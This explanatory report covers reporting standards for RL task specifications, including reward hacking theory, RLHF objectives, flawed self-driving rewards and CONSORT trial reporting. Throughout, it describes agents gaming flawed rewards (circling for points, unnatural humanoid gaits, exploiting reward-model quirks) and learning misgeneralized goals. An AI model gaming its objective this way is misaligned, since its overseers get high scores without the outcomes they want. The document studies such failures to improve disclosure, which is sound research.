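# Reporting standards for objective specifications in reinforcement learning research

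## What a task specification contains and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought higher numbers. Engineers have used RL to build strong chess and Go programs, run the cooling of data centres and, more recently, turn language models into assistants that answer questions. In every case, somebody has to decide what earns a high number. The task specification consists of that decision and the settings around it.

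Published accounts of RL systems often omit parts of the task specification. One possible remedy is to require researchers and companies to disclose the full specification. Whether this would expose bad objectives sooner depends partly on what the full specification includes, which is much more than the reward function.

### The parts of a specification

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms using a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The *state* is the current room temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off, and the *reward* is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the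 policy towards actions that received more reward.

One run of a task is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is its *return*. Later rewards often count for less than earlier ones:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Every reward counts in full when $\gamma = 1$, but a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value when $\gamma = 0.9$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the chance events in the task.

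The reward function is only one ingredient of the quantity that training maximises. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ask researchers to report three others as well: the discount factor, the termination conditions (the events that end an episode) and the duration of a time step. The environment is also part of the specification, since it determines which states can occur, which actions are available, where episodes start and what each action leads to. Papers often omit some of these. The time step is especially easy to forget because the formula counts steps, not seconds. Habit may also play a part. Most RL research uses established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions, as Roy observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so many researchers never have to write a specification themselves.

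A small example shows how much the other parts of the specification matter. In a racing game, an agent (the usual word for the system in training) commits at the start to one of two courses. It can circle for 1 point per step, or it can drive to the finish, which earns 50 points on the tenth step and ends the episode. The designers want it to finish. The reward function is the same in every row of this table.

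| Step limit | Discount factor | Return from circling | Return from finishing | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 50 | circling |
| 40 steps | 1 (no discounting) | 40 | 50 | finishing |
| none | 0.99 | 100 | about 45.7 | circling |
| none | 0.9 | 10 | about 19.4 | finishing |

With no step limit, circling earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Finishing earns $50\gamma^9$, because the count starts at zero and the tenth step has $t = 9$. Finishing earns more only if the discount factor is between roughly 0.76 and 0.975. Above that range, the endless single points are worth more than the prize, and below it, discounting reduces the prize too much by the tenth step. A reader who had only the reward function could not tell which behaviour training would favour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues,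 2022) cites a similar case from a real boat-racing game, in which the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Changing the time step can also reverse the result. Suppose each step lasts one second, so the 40-step limit is 40 seconds, and finishing earns 50 points while circling earns 40. If an engineer halves the step but keeps the 40-second limit and the 1 point per step, circling earns 80 points and beats finishing. The effect of discounting also depends on the time step. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates this effect for self-driving cars, where a step often lasts 100 milliseconds. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward only 2.2 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its value. With a factor of 0.99, the same drop takes 22.9 seconds, so events a minute away still have almost no influence on what the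 car learns.

Even "a limit of 100 steps" is ambiguous. If the limit is a rule of the task, nothing after step 100 counts. If the engineers cut episodes off there for convenience, Knox advises adding an estimate of the reward still to come, so that the agent learns as though there were no limit. Termination also determines whether adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best. Under the 100-step rule, subtracting one point per step lowers the total for circling to 0 but the total for finishing only to 40, so finishing becomes the better policy. If all episodes were equally long, every policy would lose the same amount and the ranking would not change.

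The whole table is correct only if the environment makes the agent commit to one course at the start. If the agent can change course, its best plan under the 40-step limit is to circle for 30 steps and then drive to the finish, which earns 80 points.

None of these parts records what the designers wanted. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward that expresses it to the agent. They prove that standard reward functions, which ignore the history before the current step, cannot express some tasks exactly. In one example with two states and two actions, the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward function that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal makes the unacceptable one optimal too. A suitable reward function does exist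 if the three only have to outscore the fourth. A complete and accurate specification may therefore still be a compromise, and readers can judge that compromise only if they know what task the designers had in mind.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Knox and colleagues object to the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective, but it has stuck. Skalse and colleagues give the idea a formal basis. They compare a proxy reward function, which training uses, with a true one, which captures what people want. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

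$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the score and makes the real result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first result at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, omitting only the kitchen, it never ranks a worse result above a better one. Omissions are therefore sometimes harmless, but nobody can tell which ones are by looking only at the proxy.

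If policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict, because it establishes that a harmful change of policy exists but not whether training will ever find it. The modest lesson for disclosure is that a published reward function needs a statement of the true performance measure beside it. A training curve is a poor substitute, because in several experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the proxy and true returns rose together at first, and then the true return collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

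### How RLHF builds its reward

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. It starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and taught to follow instructions.

The developer first agrees on written instructions with the firm that supplies the human raters. Lambert describes these as detailed documents with many corner cases and priorities. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT inherited. A rater then sees a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale that developers later reduce to a win or loss. The winning answer may be only the less wrong of the two.

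From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater choosing $y_c$ depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training minimises the loss

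$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they tie, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous cases, the raters' expertise, the wording of their instructions and disagreement about values, all of which the score combines into one number.

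The last stage is reinforcement learning proper. The language model is now the policy, a prompt and its answer make up a whole episode, and there is usually no discounting. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical. Engineers estimate it by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Without some restraint of this kind the model can learn too much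 from the reward model's quirks and drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of odd characters. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 use the penalty, according to Lambert. InstructGPT's objective had a further term, which rewarded the model for predicting ordinary documents and was there to repair performance lost on standard language tests.

The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, is as much a part of the objective as the discount factor was in the racing game. In theory, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B two points higher. With the same raters, comparisons and reward model, the trained model gives B about 45% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and about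 86% of the time if $\beta = 0.5$.

The training code contains the loss, which takes one line, and the penalty, which takes a few more. Both are much the same from one developer to the next. Objectives differ in their rater instructions, comparisons, prompts, and reward and reference model weights, none of which are in the code. The value of $\beta$ may well be in a separate settings file. The objective is somewhat simpler to examine in newer training for mathematics and programming, where a program that checks answers replaces the reward model. A reader can inspect this grader directly, but has to know both which text it receives and what it does with that text.

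### Where the fault lies

Sometimes the written specification is wrong. Knox gives the example of a maze in which the agent should reach the goal as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per step until the goal works, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. A reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move fails, although it looks just as sensible, because the agent gets the most reward by stepping back and forth and never arriving. When a paper discloses its specification, a reader who knows the task's purpose can look for faults like this by taking two behaviours that everyone would rank the same way, adding up their rewards by hand, and checking whether the totals agree with the ranking. Knox and colleagues recommend this check, which doesn't require access to the trained system.

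In other projects, the specification is sound but the software doesn't follow it. Some algorithms clip large rewards before learning from them. In the 40-step race, where finishing earns 50 and circling earns 40, code that caps each reward at 1 would reduce the reward for finishing to 1 and leave the total for circling at 40. The discount factor can also differ. Knox distinguishes the factor that defines the task from the one used in the learning algorithm, which engineers often set lower, usually at 0.99 or below, to keep training stable. Readers can't detect either difference from a written specification, however complete it is. They would need the code and settings from the actual run, or a log of the rewards the agent received during training.

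Even when the specification is right and the code implements it faithfully, the policy can learn a different goal that earned the same reward during training. For example, if the finish line is always to the east during training, an agent may learn to drive east rather than to the finish line. Many researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* and use *specification gaming* for the exploitation of a badly written objective, though *Reward Function Design*, a glossary of such terms, notes that some of them have several conflicting definitions. Because the specification is correct, reading it will not reveal a wrongly learned goal, so someone has to test or examine the policy.

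### Disclosure to whom

Publishing a specification lets anyone check it, including people the developer would not have thought to ask. Developers publish very little of their RLHF specifications. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. This is partly because developers are reluctant to publish and partly because data suppliers' standard contracts often forbid customers to release the data they buy.

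Disclosure to journal or conference reviewers reaches a handful of specialists. They can ask for material that the published paper will leave out, and can hold the paper back until they get it. But they have limited time, usually see the work after training has finished, and have no say over whether a company deploys the system.

A regulator with the right legal powers could demand confidential material before release, including rater instructions and reward models, and act on what it found. But outside researchers would never see the documents if they stayed confidential, and some of them may be better placed than the regulator's staff to spot a flaw in a grader.

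## Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Driving is a useful test case because people largely agree on what bad driving is, so a reader needs little expertise to judge a published reward function. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that used RL to train driving systems. Thirteen came from leading robotics and machine learning venues and were all they could find there. The other six came from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They chose 10 of the 19, arbitrarily by their own account, and tried to reconstruct each paper's full task specification.

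Of the 10 papers, only CIRL (Liang and colleagues, 2018), which presents a camera-based driving system, thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Knox's team had to write to the researchers behind the other nine. Some gaps were small, and a paper on crossing intersections by Isele and colleagues (2018) seems to have lacked only the discount factor. Other details were hard to recover after just a few years. CARLA (2017) introduced a driving simulator that several of the other papers used, but its first author could only suspect that the discount factor had been 0.99. Min, whose team published a highway-driving paper in 2019, did not know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted and had no access to the length of the route.

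The papers gave most of their reward formulas but left out some details, such as units. Reviewers saw the formulas before publication and anyone could read them afterwards, so the papers are also evidence of how much readers notice when they can see a reward function.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks that a reader can apply to a reward function. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning to look more closely.

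| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for a style of driving, with no argument that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 used shaping rewards; 2 more were arguable |
| 2. Preference order | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally | None of 9 demanded safer driving than the estimate for a drunk 16–17-year-old |
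| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in the trained system that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case; one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that charge for the same harm, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until training gave good results | All 8 teams that described their process |
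| 8. Incomplete description | A missing reward function, discount factor, termination condition or time step | 9 of 10 |

### Crashing against staying parked

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, so that drive should have the higher return. Knox calls such comparisons the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

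Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per metre on a 1 km trip and deducts 100 points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and ends with 400, while a parked car gets 0. Training on this reward would favour crashing halfway over not driving.

The same calculation is possible for nine of the 10 papers: CARLA, CIRL, and one paper each led by Isele, Min, Jaritz, Chen, Cai, Wang and Toromanoff. In the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible.

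| Reward function | Return from crashing halfway | Return from staying parked |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 |
| Jaritz (2018), a racing game | 532,980 | 0 |
| Min (2019) | 673.9 | 0 |
| Chen (2019) | 601.5 | −50 |
| Toromanoff (2020) | 599 | 25 |
| Wang (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| Isele (2018) | −10.1 | −1 |
| Cai (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 |

Only the last two reward functions rank the drives correctly. The racing game is a special case because the safety standards of a public road shouldn't apply to it.

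CIRL is the most instructive failure because its paper was the one that reported its reward completely. The reward includes the car's speed in km/h at every step, and there are ten steps per second, so driving at 60 km/h for the 30 seconds before a crash earns 18,000 points. Hitting another vehicle loses 100 points, which is less than the car earns in two tenths of a second at that speed. A second spent across the opposite lane loses another 1,000. The imbalance is greater in CARLA. On the review's reading of the formula, damage runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002, so the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

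For the crash in Cai's system, LeTS-Drive, the review's appendix prints −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only this larger loss leads to the review's final result. Readers can find and correct the error because the appendix states every assumption and term.

### The price of a crash

A reward can pass the crash test and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues add a third drive, which reaches the destination safely. They then look for the probability of success, $p$, at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

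$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If the crash penalty in the invented reward is raised to 10,000 points, crashing halfway returns 500 − 10,000 = −9,500, a safe trip returns 1,000, and staying parked returns 0. The equation becomes $0 = 1000p - 9500(1-p)$, so $p = 9500/10500$, or about 0.905. A car that completes more than 90.5% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest scores better than one that never moves.

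The review converts this probability into a distance:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length in km}$$

The fraction is the number of safe trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. In the example, they add up to 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 trips of 1 km, or one crash per 10 km. For this reward, the distance per crash in kilometres is always the penalty divided by 1,000, because a penalty of N points cancels the points for N metres of driving.

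The review estimated the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16–17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. None of the nine reward functions required a lower crash rate than this. The seven that failed the crash test set no limit, because driving that is certain to end in a crash still scores higher than staying parked. Isele's reward breaks even, meaning that driving and staying parked score the same, at one crash per 0.11 km. The strictest reward, in LeTS-Drive, breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenage drivers. For the invented reward to break even at the teenagers' rate, its crash penalty would have to be about 2 million points.

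The comparison is rough because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, whereas the LeTS-Drive figure is for a collision at about 5 km/h, the system's average speed. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty grows with the square of the speed. Recalculating with a crash at 36 km/h and everything else unchanged moves the break-even point to about 45 km, still far short of 2,000 km.

A low crash penalty can help during training. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if each crash subtracts millions of points, its best option may be not to drive, so it never learns how. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens. They suggest starting from a better policy, or setting the true penalty first and then training with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the car improves. The smaller penalty is part of the training method, and a paper can report it separately from the objective.

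For some harms, no penalty may be large enough. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses of RL, advises against expressing absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can violate them in exchange for other rewards. As the calculation above shows, enough reward elsewhere will outweigh any finite penalty.

### Why the reward function is not enough

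These checks compare returns, which depend on the whole specification, including when an episode ends. For example, Isele's reward deducts 0.01 points per 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. A parked car loses only 1 point because the episode ends after 20 seconds. If the limit were longer than 202 seconds, a parked car would lose more than the 10.1 points lost in the crash, and the reward would fail the test.

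In Toromanoff's paper, a stationary car on an open road still earns a quarter of a point per step, under the review's assumptions about speed. It scores lower than a car that crashes only because the episode ends when a car stops without a reason. The review assumed that the episode would end after 10 seconds of standing still. Without that rule, a car that stood still for more than four minutes would score higher than the one that crashed.

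Shortening the time step can also reverse the ranking, as it did in the racing game, if the reward function gives a reward at every step but penalizes a crash only once.

Knox and colleagues computed all their returns without discounting, reasoning that a task with a natural end usually should not have any. But nearly all the papers discounted rewards during training, which can change the result. Under the invented reward with the 10,000-point penalty, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with steps of 0.1 seconds earns 1 point on each of 500 steps and then crashes. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the 500 points to about 99 and the penalty to about 66. Seen from the start of the trip, the drive that ends in a crash is then worth +33, while staying parked is still worth 0. Discounting therefore makes the penalty fail a test that it would otherwise pass.

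A paper has to give both the task's discount factor and the algorithm's. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that performance figures usually omit the discount factor, although it is central to most algorithms, and asks for separate training and evaluation values.

### Rewards for driving style

Most of the driving papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, not only safe arrival. Researchers add these shaping rewards because an agent rarely arrives at first, so a reward for arrival alone gives it little to learn from. Among the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues found rewards or penalties for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight, changing lanes and having the turn signal on. Good drivers tend to keep to their lane, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

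Some shaping methods guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The classic one, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in effect rewards the agent for reaching a promising position and subtracts that reward when it leaves, so that going round in circles gains nothing. Eight of the 10 closely studied papers used shaping. None of them separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether shaping would change the best policy, and only two acknowledged that they were using it. One of these, Jaritz's racing paper, reported the mild loophole in the table. Its car always tried to stay in the centre of the track, even where a faster line existed, because the reward favoured the centre.

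*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that even slightly confusing a useful step with the goal itself can produce severe misalignment. This can happen when an agent can only rarely reach the highly rewarded states but can often visit states that are valuable mainly as a route to them. A small bonus for visiting those intermediate states can then add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

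Readers of the driving papers also had little chance of tracing bad behaviour to the reward. Only three of the eight papers that used reward shaping reported the return of their trained cars. The others compared cars on measures such as success rate, which are closer to what people want. But if a car crashes often, these measures don't show whether training failed to optimise the reward or succeeded in optimising a flawed one.

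### Trial-and-error reward design

Designers commonly arrive at a reward function by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, adjust the reward and repeat. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this, typically by adding several terms together and tuning the weights. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why their review found no catastrophic loopholes, since the designers would have seen a car driving in circles and changed the reward. But tuning removes only the faults that show up in the designers' training runs.

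Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then ran experiments in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The true performance measure is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

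The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked them by true performance. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlation 0.07). One function did very badly at 0.99 but very well at 0.8. A paper that prints a tuned reward function without its discount factor may therefore omit the setting that made the function work.

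Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with RL experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward and train an agent. When food and water were close together, 83% wrote a reward whose best policy solved the task. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least when food and water were close together. Of these, 15 had rejected an earlier version that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

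The most common cause of invalid rewards was scoring each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up the scores over time. Most participants (83%) did this. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns 0.3 points a step and avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food. A reviewer who judges a published reward term by term could easily make the same mistake. The evidence comes from one toy task and a one-hour session, though real tasks are unlikely to be easier to specify.

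Language models can now run this loop themselves. In one round of Eureka, a well-known example, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button, and the resulting success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, also tested whether high scores meant good behaviour. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the training algorithm was not the cause, the researchers wrote two simple scripts by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards.

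The panel had only two raters, both from the research team, but the scripts are strong evidence by themselves. The benchmark ships its reward with the environment, so any user could have examined it. But finding the fault required looking for a silly behaviour that would score well, which is another form of the crash test.

### One intersection standing for a city

A paper can describe its environment exactly and still mislead readers about the task. Researchers often test traffic-light control systems on a handful of intersections, although the goal is to control traffic lights in general. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested six methods from an existing benchmark, four using RL and two not, on 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City. They trained the RL methods separately for each intersection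 and weighted the results by how common each type of intersection was.

The methods ranked differently across the 164 intersections than on the single intersection used for comparison. On a scale where lower is better and 1 is the delay under a simple untuned timer, IPPO, an RL method, scored 0.84 on the single intersection but 1.7 across the 164, the worst of the six methods. Both conventional methods, one of which was just a well-tuned timer, beat all four RL methods. Readers needed to know which range of situations the result was supposed to cover, because more detail about the original intersection would not have revealed this change.

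### Whether omission predicts flaws

In the driving review, nine of the 10 papers were incomplete and most of the rewards were flawed. Knox and colleagues do not claim this is evidence that incomplete papers hide bad objectives, but they conjecture that a broader study would find a correlation between missing details and design faults. In later lecture slides, Knox labels the underlying idea, that missing details show a lack of attention to reward design, as speculation.

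Their own sample is too small to settle the conjecture. Of the nine papers to which the crash test can be applied, the only complete one failed, and two of the eight incomplete ones passed. If anything, this is evidence against the conjecture, but it is very weak with only one complete paper. The sample also covers only one field and the years 2017 to 2020, and the results depend on one team's judgement of what counts as shaping and what a typical trip looks like.

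Even a clear correlation would not show what a disclosure rule could achieve. If careless designers both write bad rewards and leave out details, a rule would make them report the details but might not make them more careful. The review raises the more hopeful possibility that writing out the full problem could lead researchers to notice faults themselves, but neither it nor the later studies tested this.

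The driving papers show that publishing a reward function is not enough to get its faults noticed. The formulas in CARLA and CIRL passed peer review and were public for three or four years before outside researchers worked out the returns, which takes minutes, and published the result. Some readers may have noticed the faults and said nothing, or thought them unimportant in a simulator, but the reviewers let the papers through without a correction.

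Incomplete reporting also occurs outside driving research. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied RL to computer security, such as defending networks or finding weaknesses in websites. They judged the task definition complete in 27 papers, partly unclear in 35 and wholly unspecified in 4. The reward function was among the unclear parts in only 10 papers. Gaps were more common in the descriptions of what the agent observes (22 papers) and how its actions change the environment (18). Twenty-one papers reported no training settings, including the discount factor.

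McFadden and colleagues give the example of a paper that describes rewards for detecting attacks and penalties for false alarms. Without the size of each, a reader cannot tell whether the trained system will raise an alarm about everything or about nothing. Completeness is also partly a matter of opinion. Two reviewers assessed every paper independently, and before discussion they agreed only 76% of the time on whether the task was fully specified.

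Reports from medicine suggest similar problems, though without comparable counts. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, describe evidence scattered across different models and reporting styles. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* acknowledges that reward design often takes trial and error and explains the assumptions behind its own reward terms. One assumption is that organs surgeons eventually discard are, on average, of lower quality than those they use. Because the paper states this assumption, a transplant specialist could dispute it, which would not be possible from the formula alone.

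*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* asks researchers to vary the reward definition as well as explain it, and to report what happens as a main result, because a small change that produces a very different treatment policy reveals a fault in the specification. These results would give readers evidence about the weights that a complete formula does not provide.

The security survey collected data that could test the conjecture. Its reviewers judged whether each task definition was complete and whether it modelled the real problem correctly. They found modelling errors in 23 of the 66 papers, mostly in how the papers represented the environment. Comparing the two judgements paper by paper would show whether incomplete definitions also tend to be faulty. McFadden and colleagues published only the totals, to avoid singling out individual researchers, so nobody outside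 the team can make the comparison.

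## The CONSORT rules for medical trials and their effect on reporting

The driving researchers had no agreed list of what to report about an objective, but researchers who run medical trials have had a reporting list since 1996. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or an alternative, then compare the groups on one or more outcomes, such as deaths within a year. The primary outcome is the most important of these and largely determines whether the treatment counts as a success. It is the part of a trial most like a reward function, and people in medicine have three decades of experience in getting researchers to disclose it.

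### The checklist and the journals

CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, consists of a checklist for papers on randomised trials and a diagram of how many patients entered the trial, dropped out and contributed to the results. Statisticians, trial researchers and journal editors drew up the first version, and revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. To prepare the latest version, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues surveyed 317 people, mostly statisticians and other methods specialists but also 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives, and then discussed each proposed change with 30 invited experts (*CONSORT 2025 Statement*). The new checklist has 30 items. The additions include where to find the trial's data, how the researchers looked for harms, and how patients actually received the treatment.

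The CONSORT group cannot make anyone use its checklist, but journals can because they decide what to publish. More than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT by 2012, but endorsement can mean very little. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer et al., 2012) counted a journal as an endorser if it had published an editorial in support, mentioned CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist with each manuscript. Only the last of these requires authors to submit anything, and an editor or reviewer still has to compare the checklist with the manuscript.

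Three of the 30 items deal directly with a trial's objective. Under item 14, researchers define their "prespecified primary and secondary outcomes". Under item 10, they report important changes made after the trial began, including "any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason". Under item 3, they state "where the trial protocol and statistical analysis plan can be accessed". The protocol is the trial's full written plan, and the analysis plan details the calculations.

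### A vague outcome and a complete one

The statement "The primary outcome was improvement in depression" leaves open most of the decisions needed to define the outcome. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide that accompanies the checklist, gives a complete definition.

| Part of the definition | Vague version | Complete version |
|---|---|---|
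| What the researchers measure | Depression | Total score on the MADRS, a depression rating scale |
| Metric for each patient | Not stated | Change since the start of the trial |
| How they combine the patients | Not stated | Proportion whose score fell by at least 50% |
| Time point | Not stated | Eight weeks after randomisation |

Suppose the researchers record two depression scales at weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8, and could report either the average change or the proportion of patients who improved by half. The vague version fits 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 analyses. If the treatment does nothing, and each analysis has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. The true figure would be lower, because all 16 analyses use the same patients, but still well above 5%.

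These details can also change which treatment does better, just as the discount factor and step limit changed the result in the racing game. A drug that works quickly but whose effect then fades may do better than another drug at week 2 and worse at week 8.

A complete definition can still describe the wrong outcome. For example, a patient's score may halve without the patient being any more able to work. Hopewell and colleagues therefore ask researchers to explain why each outcome matters clinically and to say whether it belongs to a core outcome set, a list of outcomes that every trial in a given field should measure. Readers can then compare the chosen measure with what patients and doctors want. A statement of the true performance measure would allow a similar comparison for a reward function.

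Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome. In one example from Hopewell and colleagues, a trial's primary outcome was death from any cause. Fewer patients died than expected, so the trial would have been too small to give a clear answer. The committee in charge therefore added a second primary outcome that counted hospital admissions for heart problems as well as deaths. The analysis that prompted the change was masked, meaning it did not show which group was doing better, so the committee could not have chosen the new outcome because it favoured the treatment. Readers who know when and why researchers changed an outcome can judge how suspicious to be.

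### Registration

A paper appears only after the trial has ended, so it is weak evidence of what the researchers planned. Registration gives readers a record of the plan to compare with the paper. Before the first patient joins, the researchers enter the trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules and outcomes in a public database. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, opened in February 2000, according to *Key ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, a presentation by its then director (Zarin, 2017).

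A US law of 1997 created the registry and required registration of trials for serious or life-threatening diseases (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). But in 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) still described registration as largely voluntary. The committee announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule covered every trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and researchers with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register them. The committee later widened its definition of a trial for studies starting from July 2008 (ICMJE, *Update on Trials Registration*).

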